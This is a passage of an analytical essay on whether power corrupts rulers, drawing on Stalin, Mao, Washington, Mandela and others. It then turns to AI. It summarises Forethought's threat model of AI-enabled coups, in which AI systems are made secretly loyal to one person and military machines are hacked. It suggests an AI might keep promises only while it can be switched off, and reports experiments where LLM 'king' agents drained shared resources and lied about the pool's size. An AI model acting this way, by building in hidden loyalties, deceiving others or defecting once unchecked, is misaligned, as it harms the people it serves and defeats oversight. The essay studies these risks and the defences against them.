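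| Soviet prisoners in German hands | 2.5 to 3.3 million | The Germans shot some and knowingly let most of the others starve |
| Soviet famine, early 1930s | 5.5 to 8.7 million | Disputed, especially for Ukraine |
| Stalin's terror, 1937–38 | 950,000 to 1.2 million | Yes, for the roughly 682,000 recorded executions; most of the others died in camps or prisons |
| Great Leap famine | 15 to 45 million, with many estimates near 30 million | Mostly no, but officials continued the policies that caused it |
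| Cultural Revolution, 1966–76 | 1 to 2 million | Many, though often by local officials and soldiers |

The figures for the terror come from the economist Michael Ellman. The range for the Great Leap is wide because nobody knows exactly how many deaths went unrecorded or how many people would have died in normal years. The historian Frank Dikötter, who gives the highest of these totals, also estimates that officials and militia beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. His critics think he overstates both the numbers and Mao's intent. For example, they dispute his reading of Mao's remark in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Dikötter thinks the remark was about food, while critics say Mao was using a figure of speech about cutting the number of industrial projects.

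Historians have a similar dispute about the Soviet famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame Stalin's policies but do not think that he set out to starve people. Timothy Snyder thinks that he starved Ukraine deliberately. In January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a nearby region, in search of food. He knew by then that this would kill people, whatever he had intended a year earlier.

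The distinction matters because the two kinds of death have different causes. Intended killings require a ruler who wants or at least accepts them, and a check prevents them by stopping him. A famine like China's can result from only a bad policy and subordinates who are afraid to report the results, so even a well-meaning ruler could cause one if he punished bad news.

### Malevolence, fanaticism or protection against coups

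In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) concluded that severe narcissism combined with a weak conscience best explains why tyrants so often ruin themselves after they have won. These traits may help a person to rise. He keeps his fantasies in check while his power is limited. Once he has consolidated it, he becomes worse at testing them against reality and begins to act on them. He becomes more erratic and paranoid, and fails more often. Her account therefore includes selection for certain traits, weaker constraints and a change in the person.

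In 1941 Hitler attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated, and that December he declared war on the United States. These decisions seem to fit the idea that power damages a ruler's mind, but there are other possible explanations. A ruler whose mind is sound can make absurd decisions if nobody tells him the truth. Hitler had also won a series of gambles against his generals' advice, from the Rhineland in 1936 to France in 1940, and a sensible person might have become overconfident after so much success.

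Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, put more weight on selection. They argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They define narcissism as an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration, and psychopathy as a mixture of boldness, callousness and impulsiveness. They admit in a footnote that judging anyone's personality is uncertain, especially when the person is long dead.

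It would also be circular to explain Stalin's killings by psychopathy if the evidence that he was a psychopath is that he killed so many people. A leader's conduct before he had great power is better evidence. Stalin's executions at Tsaritsyn support the theory, as does a purge in 1930 and 1931 in which Mao's followers tortured and killed thousands of fellow Communists. Hitler is a weaker case, since little in his life before politics suggested that he was cruel.

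Althaus and other co-authors later argued in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that beliefs matter as well as personalities. They define fanaticism as complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, and they count it as a major cause of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Fanaticism explains crimes that brought the ruler no profit, which Olson's theory and selectorate theory could not. The Nazis, for example, murdered skilled Jewish workers whom their own war industries needed.

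Fanaticism does not explain why some believers were so much worse than others. Bukharin and Peng belonged to the same parties as Stalin and Mao and shared most of their doctrine, but both wanted to treat the peasants less harshly. The doctrine may have mattered more because it made it hard for such people to resist a leader speaking for the party they had given their lives to. Fanaticism and malevolence also look much the same to victims, and often to historians, though the motives differ. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus observes that a sadist may enjoy making others suffer, while a fanatic may believe that they deserve it.

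Critics of the malevolence argument reply that purges of generals and ministers are ordinary precautions against a coup. Many dictators dismiss or rotate their officers and divide their forces between rival organisations, so that no small group can overthrow them. Hitler had the SS as well as the army, and Stalin had a heavily armed secret police. A ruler whose predecessors died in coups may conclude that sparing rivals is dangerous, whatever his personality.

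But a ruler can protect himself without killing anyone by moving a general to another post, and many people would resign, flee or never seek power if keeping it meant murdering their colleagues. Hitler carried out no great purge of his own party after 1934, and was reluctant to drop even widely disliked followers, such as Julius Streicher, if they had been loyal in the early years. Fear of a coup might explain why Stalin shot his generals, whose loyalty he could never be sure of, but it does not explain why his police filled quotas by shooting far more peasants and factory workers, who could not have overthrown him.

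## Leaders with mass followings who accepted limits, or some of them

Historians study Hitler, Stalin and Mao largely because they caused millions of deaths. Leaders selected for what they did with power cannot show how often power leads people to act that way. Suppose five leaders had the chance to remove every check on themselves and became tyrants. If nobody else ever had that chance, power corrupts almost everyone who gets it, but if ninety-five others had it and behaved decently, power corrupts one person in twenty. We could not tell which was true from the biographies of the five tyrants alone.

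Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains that a researcher who looks only at cases with one outcome can learn what they have in common, but not whether cases with the opposite outcome have it too. Scholars had noticed that five fast-growing economies, including Taiwan and Brazil, all kept tight control over their workers, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries on how far they repressed labour. Among a handful of East Asian countries, the more repressive ones grew faster. When she added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, the relationship disappeared, because those countries repressed workers just as often.

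Leaders who gave up power are a necessary comparison, but choosing them introduces the opposite bias, since people remember George Washington and Nelson Mandela partly because they left. Choosing a few leaders at random would not solve the problem, because very small random samples are also likely to mislead, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. If one in four leaders with mass followings became a tyrant, a random sample of six would include no tyrants 18 percent of the time, and three or more 17 percent of the time. The six leaders below can show that tyranny is not inevitable and suggest what prevented it, but they can't show how common it is.

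### Four who left, or never took office

In March 1783, near the end of the war against Britain, George Washington's unpaid officers discussed defying Congress. An anonymous letter urged them not to disband until they were paid. Washington called them together and talked them out of it, and in December he resigned his command.

He could probably have led a successful revolt that spring. Congress had no power to tax, and in June a few hundred mutinous soldiers frightened it out of Philadelphia. But he would have gained very little by capturing Congress. Thirteen elected state governments controlled the taxes and the militias, and he would have had to subdue them with soldiers from those same states. He would also have ruined a reputation he guarded carefully, whereas resigning only meant going home to a large estate.

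In 1796 the constitution did not limit how often a president could be re-elected. The electors had chosen George Washington unanimously twice, and he would very likely have won again. But he was 64, tired of newspaper attacks, and had wanted to retire four years earlier, so leaving was no great sacrifice. His departure still mattered a good deal to the country. If he had won a third term, he would have died in office in December 1799, and Americans might have come to expect presidents to serve for life.

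Washington showed much less restraint towards people who could not resist him. Under Pennsylvania law, enslaved people whom a new resident brought into the state could claim freedom after six months. As president in Philadelphia, Washington sent the people he enslaved there out of the state before the six months were up, and told his secretary to hide the reason from them and from the public. One of them, Ona Judge, escaped in May 1796. In September, the month he published his Farewell Address, he asked his treasury secretary to help get her back, but he never succeeded. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

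**Gandhi.** Mohandas Gandhi led the mass movement against British rule in India from 1920 and never held state office. He was president of the Indian National Congress, the movement's main party, for only one year and gave up his membership in 1934, but his followers obeyed him anyway. In February 1922, after a crowd killed 22 policemen in the town of Chauri Chaura, he called off a national campaign of civil disobedience, to the dismay of many colleagues.

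When India became independent in 1947, Gandhi could probably have had any post he wanted. He was 77, and taking one would have damaged his influence, which depended on people believing that he wanted nothing for himself. He might therefore have lost power by accepting office, unlike an ordinary politician, who would have gained it.

Gandhi could still be coercive. In 1932 he began a fast to the death against a British plan to let "untouchables", the people at the bottom of the caste system, elect their own representatives separately. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave way because he and his people would have taken the blame if Gandhi had died. In 1939 Congress re-elected Subhas Chandra Bose as its president over Gandhi's candidate, and Gandhi's allies made Bose's position so difficult that he resigned within three months. Gandhi's closest followers also found his power hard to check. In 1946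 and 1947 he tested his celibacy by sharing a bed with young women, including a teenage grandniece, and continued for some time after colleagues objected and his stenographer left.

But he had no police or army, so people could refuse him if they were willing to bear his disapproval. In 1947 the Congress leaders accepted the partition of India even though he opposed it.

Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in May 1994, after 27 years in prison, and left in June 1999 after serving one of the two terms the constitution allowed. Parliament elects the president, and his party, the African National Congress, had just won 266 of the 400 seats, so he could almost certainly have stayed. But he would have been 85 at the end of a second term, and his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, was already running much of the government. Mandela had also said that he would serve only once, and he would have had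 to explain why he had changed his mind.

He also accepted limits while in office. In September 1995 the new Constitutional Court, whose judges he had appointed, struck down proclamations he had issued about local government, and he accepted the ruling at once. This is better evidence about him than his retirement, because he was at the height of his popularity and could have attacked the court with little immediate harm to himself.

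Charles de Gaulle led the Free French in the Second World War and then France's provisional government. He resigned in January 1946 because the parties in the elected assembly wanted a constitution with a strong parliament and a weak president, and he could have stayed only on their terms. He seems to have expected them to call him back soon, so his resignation was partly a bargaining move, but he did not return to power for twelve years.

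De Gaulle returned to power in 1958, when French officers in Algeria rebelled and prepared to land paratroops near Paris. Parliament made him prime minister largely because it feared a coup, and voters approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. The Irish Times' *Personality and Power by Ian Kershaw* (2022) calls that constitution "self-serving", but it has lasted, after some 170 years of political upheaval in France. In 1962 he used a referendum to introduce direct election of the president, though most constitutional lawyers thought the procedure illegal.

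In April 1969 de Gaulle held another referendum, on reforming the Senate and the regions, and promised to resign if he lost. About 52 percent voted no, and he left the next day. Legally he could have stayed until the end of 1972, and his supporters had a large majority in parliament. But he had threatened to leave in earlier referendums to win them, and nobody would have believed the threat again if he had stayed after losing. His former prime minister, Georges Pompidou, had also already made it known that he was available to replace him. De Gaulle had in effect bound himself to Max Weber's rule that a charismatic leader must keep proving himself, and he followed it when he lost.

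### Two whom nobody at home could stop

Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in a coup in November 1799, then asked voters to approve each extension of his rule. They approved the constitution that made him First Consul in 1800, his appointment as consul for life in 1802 and his family's hereditary right to the title of emperor in 1804. People voted by signing open registers, and in 1800 his brother Lucien, the interior minister, roughly doubled the number of yes votes. Napoleon also closed 60 of the 73 political newspapers in Paris and abolished the one assembly that debated his laws in public.

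Foreign armies were the remaining check on Napoleon. After he lost most of his own army in Russia in 1812, the other powers offered him terms that would have left him on the throne of a smaller empire. Historians doubt that every offer was sincere, but he did little to test them. According to the memoirs of Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, Napoleon told him that kings born to the throne could lose twenty battles and go home, but that he, a soldier who had risen by success, could not. If Metternich reported him accurately, Napoleon kept risking war because he believed that his kind of authority would not survive a defeat.

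When the allies took Paris in 1814, Napoleon's marshals refused to fight on, and the Senate he had filled with his own men deposed him. Many of these marshals and senators could have resisted him earlier if enough had acted together. He returned in 1815 and was defeated again, at Waterloo. His civil code, his system of regional governors and the Bank of France all outlived his rule, so a leader may build lasting institutions without accepting any limits himself.

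Atatürk governed Turkey for fifteen years. He closed the first opposition party in 1925, during a Kurdish revolt. After the police uncovered a plot to kill him in 1926, special courts hanged more than a dozen people, some of them former political opponents with doubtful links to the plot. In 1937 and 1938 the army killed thousands of people in the Kurdish region of Dersim.

In 1930 Atatürk tried to create a check on his own government by asking an old friend, Fethi Okyar, to found an opposition party. The party attracted huge crowds, which alarmed the ruling party. Okyar dissolved it after three months because he was not willing to oppose Atatürk himself. The episode suggests that Atatürk wanted criticism of his ministers but not a real contest for power.

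Still, he did not start a foreign war after 1923, and he made army officers choose between their commissions and seats in parliament. The republic survived him, and in 1950 his successor, İsmet İnönü, handed over power after their party lost a free election. Atatürk deserves some credit for the institutions that made this possible, but İnönü was the one who accepted defeat. The army later overthrew several elected governments, claiming to defend Atatürk's principles.

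### What the six had in common

| Leader | Institutions that could refuse him | Rivals he could not remove | War | What he had said | Earlier conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | A weak Congress and strong elected states | The states | Resigned once peace came | The army must obey civilians | Let emergency powers lapse |
| Gandhi | The colonial state; party committees | The British, party colleagues, the Muslim League | Commanded no army | Distrusted state power and violence | Called off his own campaign |
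| Mandela | Parliament, courts, civil service | His own party; white-led business and army | Negotiated an end to armed conflict | Would serve one term | Refused release from prison on the government's terms |
| De Gaulle | Parliament, parties, voters | Other parties; later Pompidou | Came to power through two wars, ended one | Would leave if voters refused him | Rebelled in 1940, held elections in 1945 |
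| Napoleon | Assemblies he purged or filled | Foreign powers only | Almost constant | The people were sovereign | Had prisoners killed at Jaffa; led a coup |
| Atatürk | An assembly he soon controlled | Few after 1926 | Won a war, then kept the peace | The nation was sovereign | Would not give up emergency powers |

War helped bring leaders in both groups to power, so it does not distinguish them. BookPage, reviewing Kershaw's book, calls war the most important enabler of power in twentieth-century Europe and notes that de Gaulle would probably never have led France without it. The same is true of Washington, Napoleon and Atatürk. Whether a leader needs further wars to keep his position seems to matter more.

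General promises are a poor guide too, since Napoleon and Atatürk both appealed to popular sovereignty. Mandela and de Gaulle had made specific promises that anyone could check. How a leader uses temporary power looks like a more useful guide. In December 1776 Congress gave Washington sweeping emergency powers for six months, and he used them sparingly and let them lapse. In 1921 the Turkish assembly gave Atatürk, as commander, its own powers for three months. When it failed to renew them the following May, he told members that he would not give up the command, and they backed down. But enemy troops occupied much of western Turkey at the time, so he may have refused out of military need.

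### Kershaw's twelve Europeans

Ian Kershaw's *Personality and Power* (2022) compares twelve European leaders of the twentieth century, from Lenin to the German chancellor Helmut Kohl. Three of its seven general propositions concern limits on leaders. Two of these, quoted in Moore's (2024) review, are that democratic government restricts an individual leader more than any other kind, and that a leader's freedom to act depends on his institutional base and his support, mainly among powerful subordinates but also among the public. The third is that concentrating power increases the effect one person can have, often for the worse and sometimes with catastrophic results.

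The proposition about democracy fits how Mandela, de Gaulle and President Washington behaved in office. It explains their departures less well, because democratic rules allowed all three to stay longer. The proposition about support fits Napoleon, who fell when his marshals and senators deserted him, and Gandhi, whose colleagues overruled him once they were about to govern. Napoleon also fits the proposition about concentrated power. Atatürk fits it only loosely, because his great personal influence had both good and terrible results and the proposition covers only what "often" happens.

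Moore finds some of the propositions too obvious to need stating and others so broad that Kershaw seems to have fitted them to his leaders. In *Do leaders matter?* (2022), the historian Mark Edele calls them "a bit clumsy". An earlier version has a similar weakness. In *Facts don't reflect myths of power* (2004), Kershaw argued that a profound crisis can let a ruler break free even of the elites who brought him to power, but that such "exceptional" rule cannot last. It ends in collapse, defeat in war, a more open system or ordinary authoritarianism. Napoleon's rule ended in defeat, while Atatürk's regime settled into ordinary authoritarianism and later gave way to a more open system. But these four outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen to a regime, so hardly any case could contradict the argument.

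Kershaw also chose leaders for their impact. He says in *Der Mensch und die Macht* (2022), the German edition, that including "normal" leaders would have produced a different book. This is the problem Geddes described, because almost all of Kershaw's leaders came to power through a crisis, but he did not study the crises that produced leaders nobody remembers. History Today's *Personality Flaws* calls his argument circular for a related reason.

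He told the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that the main test of democratic leaders is whether they leave peacefully when defeated. That test is more useful here than the propositions. De Gaulle passed it in 1969. Washington and Mandela never lost an election as president, and Atatürk never allowed one he could lose, so none of the three faced it.

### Character or constraint?

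The constraints on these leaders better explain how badly they treated people. Like Leopold in Belgium and the Congo, they showed the most restraint towards people who could challenge them. Washington deferred to a weak Congress but hunted a woman who had no vote and no right to sue him. In October 1961, the Paris police killed dozens of Algerian demonstrators, perhaps more than a hundred, and de Gaulle, who later resigned over a lost referendum, kept the police chief in his post.

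It explains the departures less well. Nobody forced Washington out in 1796 or Mandela in 1999. Like Mandela, Sam Nujoma, the first president of neighbouring Namibia, led a liberation movement to a large majority under a democratic constitution. In 1998 his party amended the constitution to let him run for a third term, and he won it in 1999, the year Mandela retired after one. Nujoma was about ten years younger, and his party may have had no agreed successor, but the rules alone do not explain why he stayed and Mandela left.

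Leaving was also safe for Washington, Mandela and de Gaulle, who could expect to live at home, admired and free from prosecution. This supports the insecurity explanation, though they were safe partly because of how they had governed. Character and constraint are similarly hard to separate in Gandhi's case. He was famous for self-denial, so he would have lost followers if he had tried to seize power, whether or not he was tempted.

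The most plausible reading is that institutions and rivals kept most of these men from doing worse, and that character affected whether they used all the power they still had. Six cases cannot establish this, because even if each of the five factors in the table were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and six leaders can illustrate at most six of them. Researchers may also disagree about whom to compare. *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney's article on selection bias, notes that disputes of this kind often depend on the choice of comparison group. Washington, for example, looks remarkable compared with Napoleon, but less so compared with the state governors of his day, who regularly left office.

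A better sample would include everyone who had a similar opportunity, whatever they did with it. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) came close by studying presidents around the world who had reached the end of their last permitted term since 2000, about a third of whom tried to stay in office. Few of these presidents had followings like Mandela's, and some of those who left must have known that an attempt to stay would fail.

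## What the record implies for powerful AI and those who command it

Every ruler so far has needed people who could refuse him. Napoleon fell in 1814 when his marshals refused to keep fighting. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow, but a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

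Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can strike, leak his plans or disobey. If AI systems and robots did their jobs and obeyed only him, he would not have to win anyone over. Once in power, he could also replace the people who had helped him get there.

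In selectorate theory, such a ruler's winning coalition shrinks to himself alone, so he has no supporters to reward. In the irrigation model, he is the farmer with the deep well, who loses nothing when cooperation ends. Both models predict only that he would have no selfish reason to treat people well, and he might still do so because he wanted to.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes several ways this could happen. An army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and have them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of these systems controlled weapons. Or a few officials might keep the best AI for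 themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's machines. They would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

All of this requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and Forethought acknowledges that no such AI existed in 2025. Such a ruler would also need electricity, chips and repairs, so he would still depend on engineers and electricians until machines could do their work too.

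Human refusal has been an unreliable check on leaders. Thousands of German officials competed to carry out what they thought Hitler wanted. But people differ from one another. If each of 500 soldiers has a one-in-ten chance of refusing an unlawful order, about 50 will refuse. If copies of a single AI control 500 robots and all decide the same way, a one-in-ten chance of refusal leaves a nine-in-ten chance that all 500 obey. This uniformity could also make AI a better check than soldiers, because an AI that reliably refused unlawful orders would stop all 500 robots at once. Much therefore depends on who decides what the AI may refuse.

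Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders audit it for secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military AI to seize power. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before a coup, much as Hitler removed the checks on his power one by one over five years.

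### Would a completely secure ruler be kinder?

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and a writer using the name cousin_it debated how a person with this kind of power would treat everyone else. They assumed that he had an obedient AI far more capable than any human, one that does what its controller asks and does not act on its own moral judgements. They revised their statements about ten times in response to each other and still disagreed.

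cousin_it argued that the worst abuse comes from the largest gaps in power. His main example was Leopold II, who treated the Belgians far better than the Congolese. Herd replied that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superhuman AI would gain nothing by forcing people to work. But being useless to a ruler is no protection either. As cousin_it pointed out, the early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour. It wanted their land.

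The comparison of Belgium and the Congo supports cousin_it's view, but he goes too far in saying that abuse depends mostly on the power gap and not on the ruler's other circumstances. People have almost complete power over both pets and factory-farmed chickens, but they want different things from them, and treat most pets kindly and most of the chickens badly. In the ultimatum game, too, proposers became less selfish when the other player lost all power to respond.

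Herd argues that competition for power, and the fear of losing it, made rulers worse, and that people have mistaken this for an effect of power itself. Every ruler in history could lose power, and many risked torture or death for themselves and their families if they did. A ruler whose AI made him completely safe, he argues, would have no reason to be cruel. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so most rulers would behave well once they were safe, and would improve over decades or centuries of reflection.

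This is the strongest form of the insecurity explanation, and the evidence on dictators counts against it. Frantz and her colleagues found that repression rose as dictators gained personal control. Herd could fairly reply that none of those dictators was completely secure, since they could still fall ill or lose a war. But if no ruler has ever been secure enough to test his claim, there is no historical evidence for it either.

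Some people have held much smaller powers in complete safety. The diplomats in New York had nobody to fear, but many of them parked illegally, and they got worse with time. Students who led groups in the laboratory could not lose their positions, and those with more power took more money. The stakes were far smaller than in ruling the world, but these cases show that people break cooperative norms even when they are not afraid.

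Physical safety also doesn't remove every fear. A reader of the debate pointed out that many safe and healthy people still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might want to control opinion. Herd agreed that this was a concern and suggested that the easiest way to win people's good opinion would be to give them what they want. He also thought that a ruler could have the AI make everyone admire him, and that this need not do much harm in itself. Many people would regard it as one of the worst things a ruler could do, because it would take away even their ability to disapprove of him.

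### Ignorance, flattery and cheap generosity

Herd also blamed much of the suffering under dictators on ignorance, because their subordinates lied to them, which an honest and highly capable AI would not do. He estimated that famines caused by bad management had killed at least ten times as many people as malice had, though the estimate depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but accepted.

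For Hitler, Stalin and Mao together, this is too high. By mid-range estimates, the famines under Stalin and Mao killed about 37 million people. About 11 million died in the Holocaust, as Soviet prisoners in German hands, in Stalin's terror and in the Cultural Revolution. Historians still dispute how far Stalin intended the famine in Ukraine. Even so, Herd is right that an adviser who could not be frightened would have been very valuable in China in 1958.

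cousin_it doubted that rulers would accept such an adviser. They have always wanted yes-men, he argued, and a flattering AI would let a ruler drift into a world of his own. As evidence he cited a demand by the US government that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict what the government did. But an AI that never refuses an order need not flatter anyone. A ruler who wants to be obeyed usually also wants to know how much grain he has, and could ask for an AI that tells him the truth and then does whatever he says.

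A ruler might not listen to his AI, though, just as Stalin did not listen to the warning of a German invasion. Herd answered that a ruler would have to order his AI to soften its answers and would remember doing so, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Herd admitted that rulers might give that order anyway.

His strongest argument for optimism is that a ruler could be generous by giving up only a small share of his wealth. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a ruler who kept 99 percent of it and shared the rest equally would still give people ten times today's average income. He would need to care about them only slightly to do this, and most people give at least something to strangers.

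cousin_it replied that rulers who compete with each other cannot afford even that 1 percent, since whoever spends least on ordinary people has the most left for the contest. Herd was also pessimistic about rival rulers, and this was one of his reasons for preferring a single one. But a single ruler might still prefer some people to others, or have the AI create new beings that he liked better. He might also insist on converting everyone to his religion.

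The greater difficulty is that generosity, however easy, protects only people to whom the ruler wishes at least a little good. A ruler can be kind on average and still want one group to suffer. Hitler murdered skilled Jewish workers even though his war industries needed them. Even if Herd is right to doubt that anyone would hold a grudge for centuries, a ruler might destroy a group he hates within a year.

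It is also unclear whether the ruler would use his safety to become wiser. Herd expected reflection to lead most people to something close to concern for everyone's freedom and welfare, though they would keep a large share of resources for themselves. Another reader objected that people often examine their lives only when something has gone wrong, and that a man who can have any entertainment he likes may never do so. The study of rulers who died in office found no sign that long-serving rulers did more or less damage to growth than new ones, which gives little support to predictions that rulers improve or get worse with time.

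Herd estimated that the individuals most likely to gain control of such an AI have a 1 to 10 percent chance of being truly horrible rulers. He also thinks that fewer than 1 percent of people are malevolent, but that such people are more common in positions of power. These estimates are consistent if malevolent people are up to eleven times as likely as others to gain control. At four times as likely, for example, 1 percent of the population would supply about 4 percent of the rulers. Nobody has measured this ratio for national leaders or for the people who may one day command such an AI. Even a 1 percent chance of a horrible ruler is alarming if that ruler can never be removed.

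### One controller or many

Herd thought that giving everyone AI capable of inventing new weapons would be worse than having one all-powerful ruler, though he did not think such a ruler would be safe. If one person in a hundred would use the AI to attack the rest of the world, and a single attacker could succeed, giving it to 100 randomly chosen people would create a 63 percent chance of at least one attack.

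cousin_it rejected the assumption that a single attacker could succeed. Other people's technology improves too, so someone else's AI could design a cure for an attacker's virus, and police drones could shoot down his drones. Herd answered that defenders would have to win against every kind of weapon, including those nobody has invented yet. Preventing attacks might require watching everyone, which would give enormous power to whoever did the watching. The two men disagreed mainly about weapons, then, and only partly about human nature.

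cousin_it's historical argument for spreading power was that famines killed many millions in India under British rule, stopped at once with independence in 1947 and never returned. He is right that India has had no famine since then on the scale of Bengal's in 1943, which killed perhaps three million people. But major famines had already become rare. India had none between about 1908 and 1943, and the Bengal famine happened during a war that had cut off rice from Burma.

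Independence alone does not prevent famine. China had been free of foreign rule for ten years when the Great Leap famine peaked, and Bangladesh suffered a famine in 1974, three years after independence, under an elected government. The economist Amartya Sen credited India's avoidance of famine mainly to competitive elections and a free press, which make a famine politically damaging for those in charge. Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze also stressed that elections and a free press did much less to reduce everyday hunger, which the press seldom reports.

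If Sen is right, India is a good example of what happens when people can remove a government. But it is a poor guide to giving everyone powerful AI, because each Indian voter gained a small share of control over one government and no means of killing a million people. A society could let voters decide how a few powerful AI systems behave without giving every voter their own. Both men would have preferred not to build such AI, or to build one that acts on human morality instead of obeying a particular person.

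### Would power corrupt an AI?

An AI could also hold power itself. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's evolutionary theory, people enjoy power and are corrupted by it because corrupt chiefs once left more descendants. If this is right, the tendency is a human adaptation, which is encouraging because a mind designed by engineers would have no such ancestors and would lack the tendency unless someone built it in.

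Today's AI systems are not designed in quite that sense. Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict a huge amount of human-written text, and then train it further to behave as they want. It could therefore learn the habits of powerful people without having evolved them, much as it learns to write like someone who is homesick. But that text describes both George Washington's resignation and Stalin's purges, so knowing that models learn from people is not enough to predict which example they will follow.

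An AI also doesn't need to share any human weakness to stop cooperating. Like the farmer in the irrigation model, it might keep its promises while people could switch it off and break them once people no longer could, without changing at all. Yudkowsky has long warned about this kind of AI. His argument gives some reason to doubt the changed-person explanation for AI, but it doesn't weaken the loosened-constraint explanation.

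### AI kings

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they hold power over one another. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted the human experiment with bosses and kings for four AI agents, all running on the same model, and extended it from one round to as many as twelve.

The agents share a pool of 120 dollars. In each round an ordinary agent can take up to 30, in multiples of 3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 120, but if less than 12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. As in the human game, a boss and a king both move last, but only the king can take everything left. In a further version, the king first tells the others how big the pool is and can lie about it.

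Every agent has an incentive to take too much from the pool. An agent who takes 3 dollars gains only 1, because money is worth a third as much outside the pool. Everyone has an equal claim on what remains, so taking the 3 dollars also costs each agent, including the taker, 75 cents. The taker ends up 25 cents better off, but the group loses 2 dollars.

Borah ran each version five times with each model. These are the numbers of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, for the six models in the main comparison.

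| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six (of 30) | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Averaged over the six models, the survival rate was 53 percent lower with a boss than among equals, and 77 percent lower with a king. In five other models, it fell by an average of only 12 percent under a boss, but by 68 percent under a king. With one of these five, Gemini-3.1-Flash, the pool survived in every run with an ordinary king. So kings were dangerous in most models, while the harm done by bosses depended much more on the model.

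This is weaker evidence than it seems that power makes AI agents greedy, because a selfish king with any foresight would behave like Olson's settled bandit and leave enough in the pool to keep the game going. Suppose each of the other agents takes 12 dollars, leaving 84. A king who takes all of it earns 28 and ends the game. If he takes 24 instead, the remaining 60 doubles to 120 and the next round starts with a full pool. He then earns 23 in every round but the last, when he can empty the pool and earn 28, for a total of 281. The kings who emptied the pool in round one therefore acted against their own interests as well as everyone else's.

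Either greed or poor foresight could therefore explain the collapses. To test this, Borah asked the models separate questions about the game. They were almost always right about how the pool would regrow, and 92 to 96 percent of the time they chose a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds instead of taking the maximum at once. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet its kings emptied the pool within a round or two. Borah concludes that the kings' behaviour, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapses.

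The tests show that the models had the necessary knowledge, but are weaker evidence that the models used it. Recognising the better of two strategies in a question is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Borah's prompts also gave every agent a formula for its payoff "this month" but no instruction to maximise its total over the game, so a king that emptied the pool may simply have been applying that formula.

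GPT-4o's kings are more revealing because they did look ahead. In round eleven they took about 15 dollars, explaining that this would keep the pool healthy. In round twelve they took about 75, explaining that there was no future left to protect. The other agents gave the same reason for taking more. Human annotators had judged 90 percent of a sample of these kings' reasoning to be prosocial, but the kings showed restraint only while it benefited them. The loosened-constraint explanation predicts this, since the discount factor *d* falls to zero in the last round.

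Borah also compares the first moves of AI and human kings, and finds that GPT-4o's kings took almost the same amount as people, 17 dollars against 18. But the two figures seem to measure different things, because the human one leaves out the 30 dollars that any player could take and the AI one includes it. With the 30 dollars included, the average human king took about 48 dollars, much more than the kings played by GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 or o4-mini. However, the human kings played only once, while the AI kings had eleven more rounds to lose, so the comparison doesn't show which were more generous.

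The words "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to act out a story. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini's kings still destroyed the pool and GPT-4o's still preserved it. There was no similar test of the word "boss", though one would be useful because a boss has no more right to take money than the other players and differs from them only in moving last.

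Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the size of the pool so that the others would take less. Lying gave the king a larger share but did not clearly make the pool collapse sooner than under an ordinary king. The game had encouraged lying by warning the other agents that the king's announcement might be false.

Limiting what the most powerful agent could take made the pool last much longer, without any change to the models. Averaged over the six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds with a boss, who could take at most 30 dollars, and 4.5 with a king, who had no such limit. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

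### AI managers

A king can take other agents' money, but most people with power at work can only reward or punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents managed other AI agents.

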